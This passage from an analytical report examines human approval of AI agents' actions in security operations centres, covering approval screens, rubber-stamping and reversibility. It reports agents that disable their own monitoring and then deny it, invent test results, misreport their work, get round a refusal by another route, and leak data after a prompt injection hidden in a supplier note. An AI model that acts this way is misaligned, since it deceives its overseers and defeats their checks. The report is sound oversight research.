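The analyst has to judge the blocking rule in action (c) from what the approval screen shows. Even a careful analyst can misjudge an action if the screen shows a command but not its effects, if the harm comes from steps the agent has already taken, or if the agent wrote the only description of what it is doing.

### Commands without their effects

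Much of the evidence on approval screens comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer and ask for permission as they work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of these agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw that had not yet caused known harm.

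User approval played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. The two groups overlap slightly.

In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. The user had to work out from the code that its only effect would be to change one word. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Whoever approves a routine-looking request to run a file called "setup.py" authorises all the code inside that file.

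Public reports show what kind of information was missing, but they can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely report an approval that went well. For action (c), the missing information would be a list of the programs that the rule matches on the company's computers.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen them, so the user approves the actual changes instead of a command that might cause them. This works for files, but a SOC cannot disconnect a server provisionally to see what breaks. It has to rely on a prediction, such as the simulation report that SENTINEL-RL attaches to severe measures.

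Approvers also don't always read what the screen does show. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Checking which file the request names, as 31.8% said they do, would not reveal what "setup.py" does.

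The volunteers described their own habits, so the true share of careful readers may be lower. They also cared about whether they could undo an action, and Salerno and colleagues recommend including this information in prompts, along with the recovery method.

### Harm in earlier steps

An approver can fully understand a request and still miss the harm it would cause. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An attacker has hidden an instruction in a supplier's note that leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request doesn't show that the report contains the full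 invoices.

Something similar could happen in a SOC without an attacker's help. Suppose three administrators can unlock accounts, and the agent has already disabled two of their accounts on reasonable suspicion and now asks to disable the third. An analyst who has just come on shift sees one sensible request, but approving it would lock out the last administrator who could restore the other two.

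Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen helps. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens:

- **Bare prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact details:** the description plus the precise file, recipient and other settings.
- **Full log:** all of this, plus the user's original instructions and every earlier step in time order.
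- **Summary of consequences:** the same facts as the full log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated next to the buttons.

In the invoice example, the summary states that the attachment contains material from the full invoices but does not label this as a violation, so the participant still has to check it against the instructions. Each participant judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

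| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary added about 17 seconds to the median decision time compared with the bare prompt, a small delay relative to an average breakout time of 29 minutes. However, participants also rejected more legitimate requests, which matters more when unsafe requests are rare. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, people shown the summary would reject about three more unsafe requests and about 58 more legitimate ones than people shown the bare prompt. In a SOC, some of those 58 could be requests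 to contain real attacks.

Approvers probably accept fewer unsafe requests with the summary than with the full log, but the experiment can't rule out that the summary makes no difference or does slight harm. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the summary and 39 of 120 with the log. Each group had only 20 people, who made six of these decisions each, so a few unusually cautious people in one group could account for the gap. After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

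Unlike logs, summaries also depend on software to find the consequence, and the software can miss it. In a separate test without participants, the monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 violations. It found 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when some records were missing. An approver who relies on the summary may take the lack of a warning as a sign of safety.

### When the agent describes its own work

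A log is useful only if it is accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant was ordering pizza and side dishes. The agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

Agents' summaries also leave out most of what the agents did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic records of their actions, using 5,851 real work sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the record.

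A report can reasonably leave things out, because a summary has to be short. The researchers matched each statement to at most one action, but one sentence can fairly describe ten steps. A greater concern is that reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction, so their level of detail gave no warning of trouble. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. A manager who approved the plan could conclude from such a report that the agent had followed it.

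Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how often the reports were false, because their automated fact-checking disagreed too often with manual checks. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent gave a false account, for instance by inventing test results, in 11% of their reports of damaged files where they could tell how it had reacted. It carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%.

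In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one of the agents then falsely told its user that it had not. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

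An approver who asked that agent what it had done would have received a false answer, whatever the cause. Weakened monitoring may also leave gaps in the records that could have shown the answer was false. Approvers therefore need records that the agent does not write and cannot alter.

Hossain and colleagues' design includes such a recorder. It captures the commands the agent issues and their effects, and never uses the agent's own description. The system also ties each approval to the exact action shown on the screen, so the agent cannot change the recipient after the person approves it.

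Where the record is kept also matters. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, a tool many programmers use to track changes, stores its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete. In a SOC, the firewall and the user directory could send their logs to a server that the agent has no permission to change.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 73.0% of respondents thought they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% doubted that agents did what they claimed. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 57.9% wanted lasting information or audit logs.

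### The cost of checking

Independent records don't help if nobody has time to consult them. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the proposal is wrong, *d* the probability that the check would reveal this, *L* the loss it would then prevent, and *c* the cost of checking, including any damage an attacker does in the meantime. The check pays for itself if

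*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one proposal in ten is wrong and a check reveals half of the errors. If wrongly isolating a sales laptop delays its owner by 30 minutes, the check should take at most 1.5 minutes. If a faulty blocking rule stops 400 people from working for four hours, 1,600 working hours are lost, and up to 80 hours of checking would be justified if there were no risk of an attack during the delay. An approval screen that requires a ten-minute review in both cases wastes time on the laptop and may allow far too little time for the rule.

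People can easily overestimate *d*. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They found defects much more often in some tasks than in others, yet their confidence was about the same across tasks.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their agent's display to list what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who had wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The study was small, but it is a reason to test an approval screen on cases with known errors before trusting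 users' opinions of it.

### An AI assistant in a university SOC

One SOC made some checks both quick and independent of the agent. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork at a large university, where two doctoral researchers worked shifts as junior analysts and built an AI assistant for triage. The assistant looked up information about an alert and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Its tools were read-only, so it could not disable an account or close a ticket (the record in which analysts document an alert), and a mistaken investigation only wasted time.

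Other analysts could use the assistant during the last four months, but in the first four weeks they used it on only three tickets. The assistant gave its findings as text, and analysts would not accept a written statement that, for example, a reputation service had flagged an address as malicious. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, which defeated the purpose of using the assistant.

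The researchers then changed the software so that each lookup also opened the source's own web page and saved a screenshot. The language model could produce only text, so it could not have made up the image. Analysts could now confirm a finding at a glance and attach the evidence to the ticket, as they already did in their own reports.

Use of the assistant rose soon afterwards, and in the last four weeks recorded, analysts used it on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers also revised the assistant's instructions during this period and analysts wrote their own versions. Of the three most frequent users, one closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes and had estimated 10 to 20 minutes for the same work by hand. Another closed them in a median of 7.6 minutes and had estimated about 15.

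Banstola and colleagues examined 108 of these tickets. In 98 of them, or 91%, the analyst's final report reused some or all of the assistant's text. Analysts kept the assistant's verdict in only 67% of tickets and its recommendation in 69%.

### Justified trust or over-reliance

The gap between these figures suggests that analysts often kept the evidence they received but decided for themselves what it meant. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant called uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those involved a service for making a computer reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that this was ordinary on a network full of students' own devices, but the assistant had no tool that could provide that information.

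Analysts removed a recommended action on 34 tickets. Two of those actions had already been taken, but in most of the other cases an agent with permission to act would have done something the analyst thought unnecessary.

Analysts also caught errors. In one ticket, the assistant named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any lookup. It looked like a real finding, and the analyst had to ask where the address had come from to discover that it was made up.

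However, screenshots can confirm facts without confirming the conclusion drawn from them. One alert included a link to an example of malware as background information. The assistant looked up the example and reported it as if it had found the malware on the university's computer. A genuine screenshot of that lookup would show real malware, but not that the computer was infected. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. An approver would have to read the alert itself to catch this error.

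The 91% figure therefore doesn't show whether the analysts' trust was justified. Nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently, so the number of correct verdicts is unknown. Analysts also chose which alerts to give the assistant, and may have picked those they expected it to handle well. Three people accounted for 100 of the 108 tickets, and all participants had at least six months' experience in the SOC.

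When analysts changed a verdict, they almost always made it less serious. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts and made a verdict more serious in only two tickets, both of which the assistant had called uncertain. Most alerts in a SOC are harmless, so all 38 verdicts may have been right. But any attack that the assistant had wrongly called benign would be among them, and the analysts' success in spotting false alarms is weak evidence of whether they would have noticed it.

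On 26 tickets, analysts also deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain. They may have had good reasons, as with the students' devices. But a colleague who later uses such a ticket to decide whether to approve a containment will see a firm conclusion and no sign of doubt.

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much, because the analysts read the reports, changed them and found mistakes. They add that management had not officially approved the assistant and that analysts used it at their own risk, which probably made them more careful. Late in the study, one of the most frequent users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

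## How repeated approval turns into rubber-stamping

An analyst who never works without an AI assistant may have good reason to rely on it, or may have stopped checking. The approvals look the same in a log either way. Rubber-stamping means approving without an assessment that could have led to rejection. A high approval rate doesn't prove it, because if one proposal in a thousand is wrong, a perfect approver accepts 99.9% of them and someone who reads nothing accepts 100%. To tell the two apart, researchers have to plant errors and count how many of them the approver catches.

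Approvers may start rubber-stamping because they get too many requests, see harmful ones too rarely to stay alert for them, have too little time, defer to the software, or work for an employer who notices a delay sooner than a bad approval. These causes overlap but call for different remedies. For example, hiring a second analyst halves the number of requests each one handles, but harmful requests remain just as rare.

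### Deferring to the agent's verdict

The best evidence from security work concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or install malware). Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 security analysts in the trial came from outside the company.

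Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without any AI. A third group got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing a verdict and attaching a plausible reason. Every queue contained one attack whose verdict had been changed to harmless and one harmless email whose verdict had been changed to malicious. Bono also told the first group how often each kind of verdict was right.

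Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had labelled harmless, while the control group missed 17% of the same kind of email. For harmless emails the agent had labelled malicious, the error rate was 54% for analysts who saw the verdicts and 48% for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on each malicious email. Bono concludes that they did not rubber-stamp its malicious verdicts.

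That conclusion matters for containment, because an agent that proposes to isolate a computer is in effect giving a malicious verdict. However, each analyst saw only one false alarm of this kind, so the comparison rests on about 108 decisions. The results are compatible with anything from roughly a 13-point reduction in these errors to a 25-point increase. Wrong approvals are also not always careless, since analysts in the control group had no agent to defer to and still got 48% of these emails wrong.

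Bono recommends that analysts stop reviewing emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it. But analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly labeled harmless. If the agent misses one attack in five, the rate assumed in the trial, reviewing those emails would catch about another 11% of all attacks. Whether that justifies reviewing them all depends on how many there are and how much harm a missed attack would do.

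The pattern was similar in the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied. Analysts there apparently accepted every benign verdict but struck out the recommended action on almost half of the other tickets. One possible reason is that agreeing with a benign verdict ends the work, while agreeing with a malicious one creates more.

Experiments outside security suggest that the strength of automation bias depends on the task and the people doing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy and members of the public received wrong advice from an AI system on easy identification tasks. The cadets followed it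 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The gap may come from the cadets' training or from how the academy selects them.

Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) warn in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* that more automation in SOCs increases the risk of over-reliance. But *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* notes that few studies of trust in automation come from security operations, so a SOC that wants to know its analysts' error rate would have to measure it.

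### Too many requests in too little time

Estimates of how many alerts analysts face vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) found no standard benchmark and puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000. The SENTINEL-RL paper gives 10,000 to 100,000 a day for a standard SOC. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a SANS Institute paper, puts the figure for large companies at 3,000 or more. Some of the disagreement probably comes from whether people count alerts before or after software filters them.

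Even the lowest of these figures can be too much for one person. An analyst who handles 100 alerts in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each, but the fastest frequent user of the university's assistant took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket.

Analysts in an overloaded SOC may leave alerts unread or read them badly. Unread alerts are easy to count, and Fuchs reports that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. For alerts that are read badly, Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in decision quality as an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy at a later time. The evidence they cite for such a decline is analysts' own impressions and reports from practitioners.

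Laboratory studies have measured this decline. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock and respond whenever its hand jumped. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) summarises later research, in which performance on many tasks fell substantially within sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. It also cautions that many of these tasks are boring and undemanding, so the results may not apply to a busy office. They may apply better to a quiet night shift.

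The evidence on time pressure is also mainly self-reported. The security practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues thought analysts check less when rushed. The software practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. Bono paid analysts for speed as well as accuracy, but all three groups had the same incentive, so the trial can't show how much haste contributed to their errors.

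Salerno and colleagues conclude that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A manager who sees that analysts have approved the agent's last 500 requests to isolate a computer should therefore find out how they reached those decisions before letting the agent isolate computers without approval.

### When harmful requests are rare

People are worse at spotting things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock in which participants looked for malicious emails without knowing how many to expect. Malicious emails made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total, and participants detected them less accurately at 1%.

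Telling approvers to expect bad proposals may not help much. In an experiment described in *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, researchers told participants that targets would be common or rare, and separately varied how common they really were. Errors depended on the true frequency, not on what participants were told. The participants may not have believed the instructions, and other research suggests that expectations do matter. Still, an analyst who has seen 2,000 correct proposals has strong grounds to doubt a warning that the next one might be wrong.

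As an agent improves and its mistakes become rarer, human approval can become less effective at catching them. In Canale's simulation, one automatic isolation in eight hit harmless activity. At that rate, an approver who handled 20 proposals a night would see two or three mistakes a night. If a better agent made one mistake in a thousand, the approver would see one about every 50 nights. The company would almost certainly be safer overall, even if the approver had stopped reading the proposals. But the approval step would add very little to that safety, and the company would be wrong to rely on it to catch the remaining mistakes.

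Some inattention is reasonable, since checking every proposal to isolate a laptop isn't worth the effort if such proposals are almost never wrong. The danger is that approvers carry the habit over to other decisions. An analyst who has sensibly learned to click through laptop isolations may do the same with a blocking rule for all 40,000 computers if it has the same approval button.

### What it costs to say no

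Employers notice delay quickly because the queue grows, an attacker may be spreading, and targets such as CrowdStrike's old rule for detection, investigation and repair are set in minutes. A bad approval can go unnoticed, because someone reconnects the laptop in the morning and nobody asks who approved isolating it. But if an analyst rejects the isolation and the activity turns out to be ransomware, the log shows that the analyst overruled a correct recommendation from the agent.

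Incentives do not always favour approval, however. An analyst who approves disconnecting the finance server at the end of the month will get complaints within minutes, and may become too reluctant to contain real attacks. So the pressure to approve is probably strongest for small, frequent actions that the people affected rarely complain about.

There is little evidence on these incentives. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and not let people approve agent output that benefits them. It is a position paper and did not test these measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors.

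Rewarding accuracy does not seem to be enough to prevent rubber-stamping. Bono gave analysts four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one, but those who saw the agent's verdicts still missed nearly half of the attacks it had mislabelled. The study had no comparison group on different pay, so the effect of the reward on missed attacks is unknown.

Agents can also make refusal tiresome. Salerno and colleagues point out that after a refusal, agents look for another way to finish the task. One of their interviewees refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was staying within the intended limit. If people keep getting requests until they approve one, they have a reason to approve that has nothing to do with safety.

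### A dangerous command among routine ones

The largest test of repeated approval comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran commands. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would take over most of these decisions, and supported the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers.

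The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

Testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check had allowed. They stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

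That decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so regular breaks alone would leave most of the problem in place. The decline may also have other causes. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people and don't follow one person through a session. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Or they may have learned that the prompts were harmless, which is closer to the prevalence effect than to fatigue.

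People did better in two experiments with several bad requests. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half of all requests were unsafe, and participants who saw a bare prompt refused 45% of the unsafe ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions one at a time refused about 60% of those that went beyond their task. The planted command's rarity may explain part of the difference, but the tasks, participants and prompts also differed.

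Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, customers approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so most of these approvals could be correct. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast suggests that people do object when asked to make a decision they can understand and care about.

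According to Anthropic, 62% of customers have also avoided prompts at some point, either by switching off permission checks or by telling the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. If analysts in a SOC can create their own exceptions, too many requests could lead them to avoid approvals in the same way, even without a change of policy.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome because it was defending a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, so they may have been less careful than an analyst whose decisions are logged by name. They were also doing coding work, whereas an analyst is employed to be suspicious. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check stopped in the study, which matters because a check that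 blocked every command would score 100%.

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In both posts, Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves, and disconnecting a server is such a change. The study gives little support for relying on these reviews if each request arrives as one more prompt among dozens.

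### Why reviewing everything can be less safe

If attention runs out, each harmless request that a person reviews may leave less of it for a dangerous one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a formula for the reliability of a reviewer, meaning the probability that they stop a dangerous action:

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can do before they start to tire. Beyond C, each review lowers reliability by a fixed amount (the slope) until it reaches a minimum, r_min. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum at 0.2.

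A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. At the 50th review, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so the reviewer has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous action. From the 65th review onwards, reliability stays at 0.2.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions during a night shift, and ten dangerous ones are spread evenly through it. If the reviewer sees all 100, their average reliability is about 0.56 and they stop between five and six of the dangerous actions. If software instead sends the reviewer only 40 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones, and lets the rest run, their average reliability is 0.94 and they stop between eight and nine. The company is better off with the filter, even though one dangerous action runs without review, because the reviewer stops more of them in total.

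The benefit depends on how well the software chooses. If those 40 actions included only five of the dangerous ones, the reviewer would stop fewer than five, which is worse than reviewing everything. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly found, in its own simulation of fatigue, that fewer prompts helped only if the ones that mattered were kept.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, with software that scored each action for risk and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer:

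| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

So many dangerous actions get through partly because Turan deliberately chose hard cases, about two-thirds of which count as dangerous. The proportion of dangerous cases would be very different in a SOC.

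These results come from a simulation. Turan assumed how reviewers' reliability declines and did not fit the decline to real reviewers, so the finding that reviewing everything is less safe follows from the assumptions. Real people also make mistakes when fresh, as Anthropic's testers did. If reliability starts at 17% and falls to 5%, sending reviewers fewer requests still helps, but most of the dangerous ones get through either way.

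In the model, the order of reviews also matters. In the example with 100 actions, a reviewer who looked at the 40 riskiest first and then the other 60 would do slightly better than one who saw only the 40. Harmless requests make reviews worse when they use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. A SOC can sort reported emails by risk, as Microsoft's agent does, but it can't control the order of containment requests, which arrive when the attacks do.

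### Losing the skill to disagree

Rest may cure an analyst's fatigue, but it won't restore forgotten investigation skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on her research into people who control industrial processes. When a company automates most of a job, the operator does the parts that the machine can't and monitors the rest. Operators therefore no longer practise the skills they need to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training after automation than before.

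Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let an agent gather evidence and weigh explanations do less of that work themselves, and gradually get worse at noticing when the agent is wrong. Newcomers may never learn these skills. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success when training an agent, approvals from tired people could teach the agent to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make its mistakes harder to notice.

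One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way. That difference makes the user's job harder, but it doesn't show how quickly people lose their skills. Much of the paper's evidence comes from self-reports and from other kinds of work, such as essay writing.

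Some direct measurements come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for bowel growths that could become cancer, such as adenomas, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

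The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance clearly changed from the first period to the last.

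Pedersen and colleagues suggest the timing could explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did not find more growths with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case they had few habits to unlearn. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest decline.

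Like the doctors in the Polish centres, SOC analysts would usually work with AI, and they would work without it only occasionally, such as during an outage. But the doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, and the software only marked spots on their screens. An analyst who approves an agent's finished investigation may not practise investigating at all, which is closer to what Bainbridge described. Analysts could therefore lose more skill than the doctors did. They could also lose less, since investigating an alert depends less on quick visual detection and more on knowing the organisation's computers and users.

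Bono offers a small hint that practice matters in security too. Analysts with at most a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than senior analysts did, probably because junior staff sort such emails every day. Senior analysts presumably did the same work earlier in their careers. If that explanation is right, a SOC can't assume its most experienced people will be best at catching an agent's mistakes in work they no longer do.

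Automation might also leave analysts more time for the skills that matter. One analyst in the university SOC told Banstola and colleagues that the assistant replaced "boring procedural tasks so I can analyze better". The analysts who used it already knew how to do the lookups by hand. But most analysts at that SOC are students who stay for one or two years, so within a few years the team could consist entirely of people who learned the job with the assistant. When it was offline for maintenance, its three most frequent users asked when it would be back, but Banstola and colleagues did not test how well anyone worked without it.

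## Why some approved actions cannot be undone

A careless approval does less damage if someone can reverse the action in time. Security tools often have an undo command, but it only restores a setting. By the time someone uses it, the action may already have done more harm than the organisation can tolerate.

### How much time a reversal has

An action is reversible if

*N* + *D* + *U* < *T*

where *N* is the time until someone notices the mistake, *D* is the time they take to decide to reverse it, *U* is the time they need to undo the effects, and *T* is the time from the action until the harm becomes intolerable. *U* includes all the repair work, which may take far longer than sending the undo command.

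Suppose the analyst in the 2 a.m. example approved all three actions and the activity came from the backup tool. The table uses invented times to show each action in two situations.

| Action | Situation | Notice (*N*) | Decide (*D*) | Undo (*U*) | Total | Limit (*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Isolate the laptop | Owner asleep until 8 a.m. | 20 min | 5 min | 5 min | 30 min | 6 h |
| (a) Isolate the laptop | Owner on call | 20 min | 5 min | 5 min | 30 min | 15 min |
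| (b) Disable the account | Administrator phones to complain | 10 min | 20 min | 1 h | 1 h 30 min | 3 h |
| (b) Disable the account | Nobody notices until 5 a.m. | 3 h | 20 min | 1 h | 4 h 20 min | 3 h |
| (c) Send the blocking rule | Computers stay online | 30 min | 20 min | 10 min | 1 h | 7 h |
| (c) Send the blocking rule | 400 computers cannot start | 30 min | 20 min | 10 h | 10 h 50 min | 7 h |

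In (b), a warehouse system logs in under the administrator's account and has to deliver the day's orders by 5 a.m. In (c), staff start work at 8 a.m. and the company can tolerate losing their first hour. A technician needs 15 minutes to repair a computer by hand, so ten technicians need ten hours for 400 computers. Twenty could finish by 8 a.m. only if the company had them all working by 3 a.m.

Each action has the same undo command in both situations but is reversible in only one. In the other, the laptop's owner may need it too soon, nobody may be awake to complain about the account, or the broken computers may be unable to receive the command that withdraws the rule. An approver can often estimate *U* and *T* beforehand, but *N* is harder because it depends on who is watching. All three times vary from night to night, so a company that plans with averages will sometimes undo an action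 too late.

### What can go wrong with a reversal

An automated change may spread faster than anyone can review it. Within a minute, a blocking rule could reach every computer that is on, long before an analyst hears that one of them has stopped working. Withdrawing the rule would then protect only the computers that were off.

An action can also disable what staff need to undo it. If it disables the only administrator account that can re-enable accounts, nobody can restore that account. If a blocking rule crashes the program that receives new rules, staff cannot send a correction and someone has to visit each computer.

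Some actions destroy data or evidence. Suppose the agent had proposed wiping the laptop instead of isolating it. If the activity was harmless, a backup can restore only the files it had copied. If the activity was ransomware, wiping the laptop also clears its working memory, which may have held traces of the attacker or the key to the encrypted files. *U* is then infinite, so noticing the mistake sooner doesn't help.

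Other systems and people may already have acted on a change by the time someone reverses it. If a payroll program can't log in at 3 a.m. because its account was disabled, and it misses the bank's deadline, re-enabling the account at 4 a.m. won't pay anyone on time.

Finally, the old state may also be dangerous. An administrator may need the account back while an attacker still has the password. Or a patch (an update that closes a security hole) may break an important program, but removing it reopens the hole. Staff then have to weigh one harm against the other, which makes *D* longer.

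### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and receives new detection rules over the internet. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent rules against a technique that attackers had recently begun to use. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), one of the rules was faulty and crashed Windows. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed. The update is close to action (c), a rule against attackers that reaches many computers at once.

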